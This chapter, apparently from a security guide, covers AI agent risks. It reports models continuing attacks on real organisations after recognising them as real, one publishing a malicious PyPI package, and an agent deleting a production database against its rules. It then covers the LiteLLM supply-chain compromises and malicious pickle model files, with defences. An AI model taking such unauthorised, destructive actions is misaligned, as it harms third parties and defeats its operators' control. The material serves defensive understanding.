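Lemkin and Crane had chosen to use an agent, but agents can also harm people who have no part in their use. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations unconnected to the tests the models were taking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests required a model to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding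 between Anthropic and the test environment's provider had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

People had therefore supplied the first false statement, and the models acted on it. In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then gained access to more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an application at a third organisation.

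The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7's reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs, but the model continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison.

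Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation fits the open connection and the misleading prompt, but it fits less well with the four runs that continued after the model had recognised a real system. The company says the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

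### The risk over many actions

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. Even rare errors become likely if an agent acts often enough. Suppose each action has a probability *p* of causing harm and the actions are independent. The chance of at least one harmful error in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each action independently has a probability *p* = 0.1% of error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A check that stops 95% of the errors reduces *p* to 0.005% and the chance of at least one error to about 5%.

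| Actions | No check | Check stops 50% of errors | Check stops 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |

If the shop handles 30 refunds a day, each with a payment and an email, it reaches 1,000 actions in about 17 days and 10,000 in five and a half months. By then, even with the better check, there is a 39% chance that it has made at least one harmful error.

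In practice, a model's errors are correlated because it keeps receiving the same instructions and documents. A badly worded blender warranty can mislead it on every order for that blender. Errors also clustered in the package studies, where some invented names came back ten times out of ten and all five models invented the same 104 names. Four of Anthropic's six harmful runs hit the same company because the fictional target in that test shared its name with a real website.

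Suppose the shop's orders come in batches of 20 similar ones, and either all 20 go wrong or none do. A thousand actions make 50 batches. If each batch has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of any harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The expected number of wrong actions is still one per thousand, but they arrive 20 at a time. A clean record is also less reassuring, because the shop would get through 1,000 actions unharmed 95% of the time, compared with 37% if errors were independent and the average error rate were the same.

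The errors a check misses can be mostly of one kind. A check with a 95% success rate might catch every wrong amount but miss every wrong recipient. Using a second model as the check carries the same risk, because it may accept a false package name that it would also have generated.

### Validation, reversible actions and human approval

Output validation compares the model's output with a source that the model does not control. It works well for catching false statements about facts that software can look up. For example, a refund plugin can check the warehouse system to see whether a blender has arrived, instead of relying on the model's output.

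Package names are harder to validate. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a name exists in the registry stops working once an attacker has registered it. A company can instead allow only packages that it has reviewed, but this slows down developers who need something new. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names while the model generates them, aiming to eliminate invented ones. But if the list of permitted names is a copy of the public registry, it will include the attacker's package too. Asking the model to check is not enough either. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could recognise their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy, which still leaves many mistakes.

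Validation also does little to stop a properly formed request for the wrong action. The request that deleted the PocketOS database was properly formed and included a valid token, so Railway's system executed it as it would have for any other program.

Making actions reversible helps even if nobody knows in advance what the model will get wrong. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Backups also help, as long as the agent can't reach them. The developer who lost 48,218 files had kept the version history where the agent could delete it too.

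An undo function is useful only if somebody notices the error in time. A 48-hour delay would be enough for a rental firm that can't find its bookings the next morning, but not for a slow corruption of prices that the shop discovers at the end of the quarter. Some actions can't be undone. PyPI removed the malicious package from Anthropic's test, but it had already run on 15 systems. The shop can't unsend an email, but it can hold large refunds for a day.

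Human approval has to come before the action, since nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion. It helps most when an agent has misread an instruction, because the person who gave the instruction knows what she meant. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for the user to review.

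The reviewer needs to see what the action will do. The PocketOS request identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer who knew that the agent was working in staging might well have approved it. A warning that the volume held the live database that customers were using would have given the reviewer a real chance to stop the deletion.

Approval also becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful on average, a reviewer soon learns that clicking "approve" is almost always right. Reviewing 1,000 requests at ten seconds each takes her nearly three hours. If she catches 95% of harmful actions when she is fresh but only half when she is tired, the chance of harm over 1,000 actions rises from 5% to 39%. These percentages are invented, but they show how easily an approval step can look much safer than it is.

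The shop can reduce the problem by asking for approval less often. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions are large or irreversible, the reviewer can spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. Small refunds can go through automatically, with a daily limit in the plugin's code so that a batch of errors doesn't empty the account. This works only if software, not the model, decides which actions need approval. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran a destructive command despite a rule against doing so without a request.

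### The objection that these are quality defects

Some engineers would say that these incidents don't belong on a list of security threats, because nobody attacked Lemkin or Crane. In their view, an agent that guesses which database it is deleting is a bad product that needs a better model and more testing. If every false output counts as a threat, they would argue, security teams will spend their time on accuracy complaints and have less for attackers.

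This view overlooks that most of the measures that would have limited the damage are security measures. A token with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion would have protected PocketOS from a thief as well as from its own agent. Waiting for better models is also a poor plan. Claude Opus 5 reportedly confused a live database with a test one three months after Opus 4.6 had made much the same mistake. A defect can also give attackers an opening, as invented package names do. The organisations in Anthropic's disclosure suffered break-ins regardless of what the models had concluded about being in a simulation. Practitioners may underrate the problem, since Invicti notes that misinformation ranked far higher in OWASP's incident data than in practitioners' votes.

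The objection is right about output that nothing acts on. If the assistant invents a five-year guarantee and the customer never relies on it, the shop has a quality problem. But if the application saves the guarantee to the order record and the refund plugin later pays claims based on it, that false guarantee can cost the shop money on every blender it sells. A developer can create this risk by connecting one more plugin, without changing the model.

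## How malicious code enters through a software dependency

An invented package name fools only developers who don't know the right one, but an attacker who manages to publish under the name of a real, popular package can reach everyone who already uses it. These developers run their usual install command, and unless they have specified a version, their computer downloads the newest one in the registry and runs it with their permissions.

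In 2026, attackers twice spread malicious code through LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that translates an application's requests into the formats of more than 100 models. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Three's a Crowd*, its analysis of the first attack, that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments in March.

Suppose the kettle shop's gateway is LiteLLM. The server it runs on holds the keys to the shop's model accounts, and may also hold a database password and a login for the cloud company. Malicious code on that server can copy all of them. The shop might run LiteLLM without knowing it, because some agent frameworks install it as a dependency.

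### A compromised scanner in the release pipeline

LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated steps that build, sign and publish a new version, included Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used a Trivy project service account to publish a malicious version of the scanner. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where many projects keep their code and run their builds. A tag is a readable name for a version, and whoever controls the project can point it at different code. Projects that requested an older version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious one.

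The altered scanner collected credentials from the pipelines where it ran. In LiteLLM's pipeline, it could apparently reach both the code, which a scanner has to read, and the credentials for publishing that code, which a scanner does not need.

Five days later, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they seem to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the files directly. The security company Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, found the malicious code only in the packages and not in the source code on GitHub, so reading the public source would not have revealed it. The code searched for cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled the project's own.

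A bug exposed the attack, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it started another Python process, which ran the code again. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this made one user's computer run out of memory. He traced the problem to the new package and published his findings, and the news spread within the hour.

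### How many computers the March releases reached

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts PyPI's quarantine at about 11:25, which would make it about 46 minutes. A timeline republished by the crypto exchange MEXC lists 46,996 direct downloads in that time.

Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, published on the day of the attack, gives a period of at least two hours and reports three million downloads of the package a day, which would mean 250,000 in two hours. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) accepts the 40 minutes but suggests that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the malware. Those two figures don't fit together well, because three million downloads a day come to about 83,000 in 40 minutes, and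 many of those would have been older, harmless versions. The figure of 46,996 is the most plausible because it rests on a count and a known period.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The presence of a company's domain doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company, since the data might concern a single employee's account.

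### From a leaked key to a signed release

The attack of 21 October 2026 began with a mistake five months earlier. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) and *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA) summarise the project's own analysis, published on 23 October. *LiteLLM*, in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, gives more detail on the pipeline.

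1. On 27 May, the project published a configuration file by mistake. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
2. The agent platform had to propose code changes on GitHub. It did so with the login token of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, instead of a separate account with narrow permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker entered the platform with the master key and took this token, which gave full control over all of the project's code repositories.
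3. The attacker used that control to make automated build jobs reveal their secrets, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
4. Early in the week of the attack, the team relaxed a safeguard. Until then, only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office could publish a release. To deliver bug fixes to customers every day, the team temporarily allowed two engineers to trigger and approve releases between them.
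5. On 21 October, the attacker switched off the protection on the project's code and altered the release pipeline. It now fetched the source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm.
6. The attacker triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The pipeline produced version 1.107.0 and delivered it to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images, which are ready-made packages of a program with everything it needs to run.
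7. Through another engineer's account, the attacker deleted the pipeline's logs, which made the investigation harder.

LiteLLM itself wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

On the day of the attack, the project instead believed that the tokens came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, because Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text it sent. Two days later, LiteLLM warned that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, secrets in logs are a problem for gateways. On 18 March, the project had reported a bug of its own that could write customers' API keys into logs and monitoring data.

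Revoking the master key in May would have been the easiest way to stop the attack, and would probably have taken minutes. Narrower permissions would have helped even after the leak. If the token could only propose changes, someone at LiteLLM would have had to accept the attacker's malicious code. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a token with far broader permissions than its task required.

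### Code that runs without LiteLLM

A Python package's code normally runs only when a program imports (loads) it. The October malware could run without a program importing it. When Python starts, it runs instructions from certain configuration files in its package folder, a feature that lets administrators adjust Python for every program on a computer. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* explains that the attacker left the application's code alone and added such startup files to the package. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), likewise identifies these files as the means of stealing credentials.

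If the shop had installed 1.107.0 in the same Python environment as a program that prints shipping labels, printing a label would have started the theft, even with the gateway switched off.

Removing the malware is awkward for the same reason. Pip, the usual tool for inspecting and removing Python packages, is a Python program, so running it to check for the malware starts the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files without using Python and stop the background process, then preferably rebuild the whole environment from an earlier version.

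menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that a stolen key keeps working until its owner revokes it, even after the malicious software is removed. In May, the project had made the mistake of removing the file but leaving the master key valid.

### Theft of access to models

Besides AI keys, the malware targeted cloud and GitHub credentials, saved browser logins, and the files that coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor use to log in. It also tried to read the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Help Net Security notes that this shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attempt succeeded on any particular server.

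About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud and checking whether they gave access to models on Amazon Bedrock. Criminals use such access to run AI models at the account owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the account's users, roles and access keys, which could help with a deeper break-in. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, according to Martin.

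If a thief sends 100 million tokens an hour through the shop's account at 3 euros per million, this costs 300 euros an hour, or 18,000 euros in the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. A spending cap has to be set in the shop's account with the provider, where it applies to every request made with the key. A cap in the shop's gateway would not help, because a thief with the provider's key can send requests directly to the provider.

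### Downloads and infections in October

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, or 104 minutes. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, and a week has 10,080 minutes. At the average rate, the expected number of downloads in that time is:

23,000,000 × 104 / 10,080 ≈ 237,000

Wiz reported about 49,000, roughly a fifth of this. The most likely reason for the gap is that the 23 million include all versions. Many systems are set to install a particular older version of LiteLLM, and these never received 1.107.0. Others use copies on a company's own server, which may not have picked up the new release in time. The rate also varies with the hour and the day, so the average may not describe that Wednesday well.

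| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 46 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Downloads of all versions in that time, at the average rate | 96,000 | 237,000 |
| Reported downloads of the malicious versions | 46,996 | about 49,000 |
| Share of the average rate | 49% | 21% |
| Malicious downloads per minute | 1,022 | 471 |

The lower share in October is weak evidence that more users fixed their versions after the March attack, because the two counts come from different sources and some systems may have downloaded both malicious versions in March.

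A download also does not always lead to an infection. As with Lanyado's harmless test package, some of the downloads probably came from mirrors and security scanners. An automated build may fetch the same package a hundred times a day, each time on a new temporary machine, so a hundred downloads can come from one project. Malware on a machine without internet access cannot send anything out.

Other errors make the 49,000 figure too low. A developer may download the package once and build it into an image that runs on 50 servers. The figure also excludes the project's own Docker images, which carried the malware until 14:20, almost an hour longer than PyPI did. And the number of computers is a poor measure of the damage, since one build server with an administrator's cloud login can matter more than a thousand laptops without any keys.

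### Fixed versions and file hashes

The simplest defence is pinning, in which a project names the exact version of each dependency it will install. If the shop had pinned LiteLLM 1.106.2, its servers would have kept installing that version on 21 October. Pinning would also have worked in March, when LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because the project had pinned the packages inside it.

After its experience in March, the shop might have switched to the official image, but in October that image was malicious too. Anyone who asked for the image called "latest" received the malware, because the name pointed to the newest release. Such names also complicate an investigation, because the shop's engineers cannot tell from "latest" in their configuration which image ran at noon on 21 October.

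Version numbers can be unreliable too. In the Trivy attack, old tags began to point to new code. A project can protect against this by recording the expected hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The installer then rejects a substituted file even when its name and version are right. The October release had a new version number and replaced no older file, so hashes added little protection beyond ordinary pinning. They would not have helped a developer who updated at noon that day and recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

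Pins must also cover the dependencies of dependencies. In March, people who had never chosen LiteLLM received it because another package listed any recent version of it as a dependency. A project can also reduce its exposure by having fewer dependencies. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malware into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official package for Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and has never used that package.

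### Isolated builds and two approvals

Isolation means keeping credentials away from code that does not need them. It would have been a strong defence for LiteLLM in March. If the scanner had run in a separate environment with access to the code but not to the publishing credentials, the altered Trivy could not have stolen what was needed to publish a new version. Isolation was much less useful in October, because the attacker used the release steps themselves, which must be able to publish.

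Users can also isolate their builds, although this only partly protects a gateway. If the shop builds its image on a machine without any keys, malware that runs during the build steals little. But the startup files become part of the finished image and run again on the live server, where the gateway needs its keys. The shop could then let that server connect only to a list of approved addresses, covering its model providers and its own systems. This would probably have stopped the October theft, because the malware sent the stolen data to an address outside such a list. Enforcing the list automatically works better here than having a person read logs, since both attacks used addresses containing the name LiteLLM, which a person could mistake for legitimate.

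Requiring two people to approve each release protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but it protects against a thief only if stealing one person's access doesn't lead to the other's. In October, the owner's token gave the attacker a way to obtain the other two tokens, so a single theft was eventually enough to satisfy the two-person rule. GitHub could check only that the approval came from two different accounts.

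The older rule, with its single account on an office laptop, would probably have been harder to get around, because an attacker who copies a token does not get the laptop. Another option is to require each approver to touch a physical security key. But an owner may still be able to switch that requirement off, as the attacker did with the code protection. An approval rule inside the pipeline would not have stopped the March attack, because the attackers uploaded their files without using the pipeline.

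### What a signature proves

To sign a release, the publisher's software calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the check doesn't show what the file does.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets PyPI accept uploads from a project's approved pipeline. The pipeline identifies itself with a temporary credential, so there is no long-lived publishing password to steal. LiteLLM hoped the new pipeline would let users be confident that its releases "are safe and from us". The malicious October release did come from LiteLLM through the approved pipeline, and a user who checked the image's signature would have correctly confirmed that the project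 had signed it.

A provenance record contains more detail, such as which repository the code came from and which pipeline built it. Here it could have exposed the attack. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the October image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A person might easily have missed the hyphen, but the shop's installer would have rejected the image if it had required an exact match with BerriAI/litellm. However, the attacker also had full control over the real repository and could have put the malicious code there, in which case the record would have contained the right name.

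Comparing the package with the public source code would have caught the malware in both attacks, since the official source was clean each time. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns of the risk when a package doesn't match its source. In March, LiteLLM made this comparison for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Comparing is simple for packages of readable Python files but harder for compiled code, because two builds from the same source can differ in harmless ways. The October release consisted of seven packages for Windows, macOS and Linux, and LiteLLM is moving parts of its gateway to Rust, a compiled language. Comparing compiled packages reliably requires a build process that produces identical files every time.

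### Waiting before an update

A project can also refuse to install any release until it has been public for a while, perhaps a day or a week. Both attacks on LiteLLM ended within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. Waiting works only if someone discovers the malware in the meantime. In March, a user discovered it because his computer crashed, but he would not have installed the release that early if everyone had been waiting. In the October case, however, several security companies detected the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, apparently by examining new packages automatically.

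An attacker can adapt by keeping a package harmless for the first two weeks. The October malware already checked a file on GitHub regularly for an address where it could download more code. Socket found the file empty on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address at any time.

Waiting to install new versions also delays repairs. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed an SQL injection flaw, a mistake that lets outside text become part of a database command. *Security Update*, a notice by Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, located the flaw in the code that checks API keys. Under certain conditions, an attacker could therefore reach the database without a valid key. According to Penligent, the security company Sysdig saw targeted attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory reached the main vulnerability feeds.

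If a project publishes the fix and the advisory at the same moment, a waiting period has these effects:

| Wait | March and October malware | Fix for the SQL flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | Installed if the update falls in the wrong hours | 36 hours before the first reported attacks |
| 1 day | Avoided | 12 hours before |
| 3 days | Avoided | 36 hours after |
| 7 days | Avoided | 5.5 days after |

LiteLLM released the fix before publishing its advisory. A LiteLLM post dated 21 April lists version 1.83.7, which contained the fix, as a stable release, and the advisory followed on 29 April. Part of a seven-day wait, perhaps all of it, would have passed before the attacks began.

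Pinning a dependency to avoid malware can leave a vulnerability unpatched. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin a version without the malware, such as 1.82.6. But the SQL flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so an organization that pinned 1.82.6 and didn't update it had a vulnerable gateway in April.

LiteLLM had other flaws too. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of mistakes that allowed an ordinary user to become an administrator and run code on the server. All were fixed by 25 April. Another flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, let outsiders bypass the login on some installations. Dholakia and Jaffer report in *August Townhall Updates* that the project made 79 security fixes in August alone. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* mentions two more flaws that Check Point Research found in October.

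New releases can introduce accidental bugs as well as malicious code. LiteLLM recommended version 1.83.10 to fix the SQL flaw, but a change in that version broke billing at FutureSearch, and the company paid for its customers' model usage from 4 to 10 June. In July, two releases disrupted caching for Claude Code on Bedrock, and some teams' spending doubled or tripled even though every request succeeded. In September, a one-line change caused another customer's gateway servers to run out of memory repeatedly. Other users might have avoided these problems by waiting briefly before upgrading or by testing each release on a few servers first.

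A sensible rule for the shop is to wait a few days before installing ordinary releases, but to install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has confirmed that the vulnerability is real. That check should not rely only on the project's release notes, because an attacker who controls the release pipeline can describe malware as an urgent fix. During the wait, the shop can also switch off the vulnerable feature or block outside access to the gateway.

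### The safeguards after March and the changes after October

By 30 March, LiteLLM had separated testing from publishing, isolated its build environments, and made the version tags on its Docker images unchangeable. These measures, along with signing and Trusted Publishing, addressed the March attack, in which attackers stole a publishing credential and used it outside the official pipeline. In October, the attacker instead gained control of the organisation that owned the pipeline, so PyPI and the signing system handled the malicious release like any other.

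The weak point was an experimental agent platform that had nothing to do with releases. It held an owner's token, which could turn off the protection on the code that LiteLLM had just secured. The relaxed approval rule made the last step easier, but it might not have been decisive, since the attacker already had owner access 11 days before the release and could have looked for another way around the laptop requirement.

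After the attack, the project started revoking the tokens for all its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November, it has used keyless signing, in which the pipeline receives a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no stored key to steal. However, a hijacked pipeline could still obtain a valid certificate.

According to its list of posts, LiteLLM also announced a slower-changing version with long-term support on 2 November, and on 23 November it reported on a security review by the company Trail of Bits, with fixes still to come. The long-term version should reduce the number of risky updates. However, Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* shows that its image name, "lts", always points to the newest patch. A shop that uses this name would receive a malicious patch automatically, as users of "latest" did in October.

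The most debatable change is the Private Registry, available since 12 November. For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM will distribute a fix privately before publishing the patch and the advisory. It says attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw before users have updated. The April attacks, which began within two days, support this concern. Customers of the existing private release also escaped the malware on 21 October.

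But users of the public version will run vulnerable software for longer while others already have the fix. If a recipient of the private patch leaks it or is an attacker, public users can be attacked before they receive an advisory. The arrangement reduces their risk only if the private period is short and the patch stays secret throughout.

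## Model files, training data and inference servers as routes of attack

Comparing the released package with the public source code would have exposed both attacks on LiteLLM. The kettle shop can't check its small local model this way, because a model has no source code that explains what it does. Its weights come from training on data the shop has usually never seen, and an engineer who opens the file can't tell from the millions or billions of numbers in it how the model will behave.

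The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and follows them through two stages. In the first, model generation, developers collect and clean data, train a model, perhaps fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower task), evaluate it and store it. Different teams usually handle these steps, and anyone who can write to the storage used between steps can alter the model. In the second stage, integration and consumption, an organisation connects the finished model to its own application, documents and servers. The shop works mainly in the second stage, but problems from the first carry over into its application.

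AI applications give an attacker two routes that ordinary software does not: a model file that runs code, and behaviour that the model has learned from tampered data. They also add a new kind of program to attack, the inference server that opens the file.

### How loading a model can run code

To save a model, a program has to turn the objects in its memory into a file. This is called serialisation, and loading the model reverses it. Many models built with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, use Python's general-purpose format, pickle. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe a pickle file as a series of small instructions that Python follows to rebuild the original objects. To rebuild a grid of numbers, for example:

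1. One instruction imports a function by name, in this case a function that builds grids.
2. The next instructions assemble its inputs, such as the grid's dimensions and contents.
3. Another instruction calls the function, and the result becomes part of the model.

Whoever makes the file chooses the function. If the first step names a function that runs operating system commands and the second supplies a command, the third runs that command with the permissions of whoever loads the file. This happens before the model processes any customer messages. The rest of the file can contain a functional model, so the shop's assistant may work normally afterwards.

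The safetensors format avoids the risk of a model file running an attacker's commands when it is loaded, because it stores only data. The file starts with a header that lists the type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. An attacker can still put bad numbers in the file.

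That protection covers only the model file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite research on malicious configuration files that trigger code during loading even though the model file is untouched. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends TensorFlow's SavedModel format as a secure alternative to pickle, but researchers have published four attacks that misuse legitimate TensorFlow operations in SavedModel files, for instance to leak files or open a command shell.

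Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

A restricted loader is a compromise that lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list, but the list is hard to get right. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Most of the refused models were YOLO image-recognition models, which need functions that an attacker could also use.

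### Malicious models on public hubs

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 for that hub.

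A second study, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), tested 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. The two rates are close, although the samples and tools differed. Neither rate includes malicious models that the tools missed.

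Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker type commands on it. Its page presented it as a Qwen2 language model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the hub's own scanners had reported it. By 19 August, the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, including two real-world cases, which brought the real-world total to four in about 329,000 models.

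The kettle shop's risk from one carefully chosen, popular model is probably well below these averages, which give obscure uploads the same weight as famous ones. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand 706 of the pickle files in the popular repositories they studied, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found no malicious behaviour.

### Missed malware and false alarms

Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners, which examine a file without loading it, on the 41 malicious models. They compared the same tools on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files:

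| Tool | Found among the 41 new models | Found among the 84 older ones | False alarms among 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, found nearly all of the older malicious files but only slightly more than half of the new ones. It relies heavily on a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker who uses a function missing from the list has a good chance of evading it. ModelAudit did best of the four scanners, missing only three files, and it hung on all three. Fickling caught those three, so the two scanners together would have found all 41. But if a scanner also flags every harmless file, its alarms give users little reason to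 think a particular file is malicious.

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is automatic, because the 41 models are the ones ModelShield found. In a fairer test, the researchers ran all the static scanners on 10,000 models and checked the results by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. If it missed the same share in the main scan, the true total there would be about 66 instead of 41, though eight models are far too few for a firm estimate.

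ModelShield scored low on the older files for a different reason, which is that it reports only harmful actions. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 were harmless demonstrations that, for example, printed a message. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions flags these files. It is debatable whether missing them is an error, but a real attacker could write code that acts only on a particular date or computer, and a tool that monitors the model for a few seconds would miss that too.

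Malicious models are so rare that reviewers must check many false alarms to find one. The static scanners flagged 565 of the 10,000 models, but only eight were malicious, which is about 70 harmless models for every malicious one. PickleScan raised false alarms on 177 of the 706 harmless files that Qin and colleagues checked, about 25%.

Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to assess how the file would use each suspicious function. In a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the benchmark themselves and included two attacks of their own design, so DITTO may do worse on unfamiliar malware. An attacker could also try to hide a prompt injection in the file to manipulate the language model.

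A scanner's warning helps only if developers act on it. Nguyen and colleagues examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe and found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories. A model can be flagged just for using a risky format or function. Given this and the false alarm rates above, these projects have not necessarily installed malware, but many of them load files that could run code if someone replaced them with malicious versions.

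### Account names on model hubs

Code usually refers to a model on a hub by its account and repository names, such as "kettleworks/message-sorter". These names are easy to imitate. All four real-world malware samples that Ali and Case found were disguised as ordinary models or add-ons for them, including a Llama and a MiniLM. A careless developer might also miss a changed letter or an added hyphen in the account name.

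An abandoned account name is harder to guard against because the developer has made no mistake. Suppose the company behind "kettleworks" closes its account, and the hub later lets a stranger register the name. The stranger uploads a malicious model called "message-sorter", and every program that downloads "kettleworks/message-sorter" now gets the malicious file. The shop's program is affected even though its code is unchanged and the name is spelled correctly. The same thing can happen after a company renames its account, if the hub stops redirecting the old name.

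The shop can protect itself by pinning the model as it pins its packages. Hugging Face stores models in version-controlled repositories, where each version has an identifier calculated from its contents. If the shop's code specifies one exact identifier, the stranger's upload won't match it and loading will fail with an error. Keeping a copy of the approved file on the shop's own server is simpler, and the assistant will keep working even if the original disappears.

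### Backdoors in a model's weights

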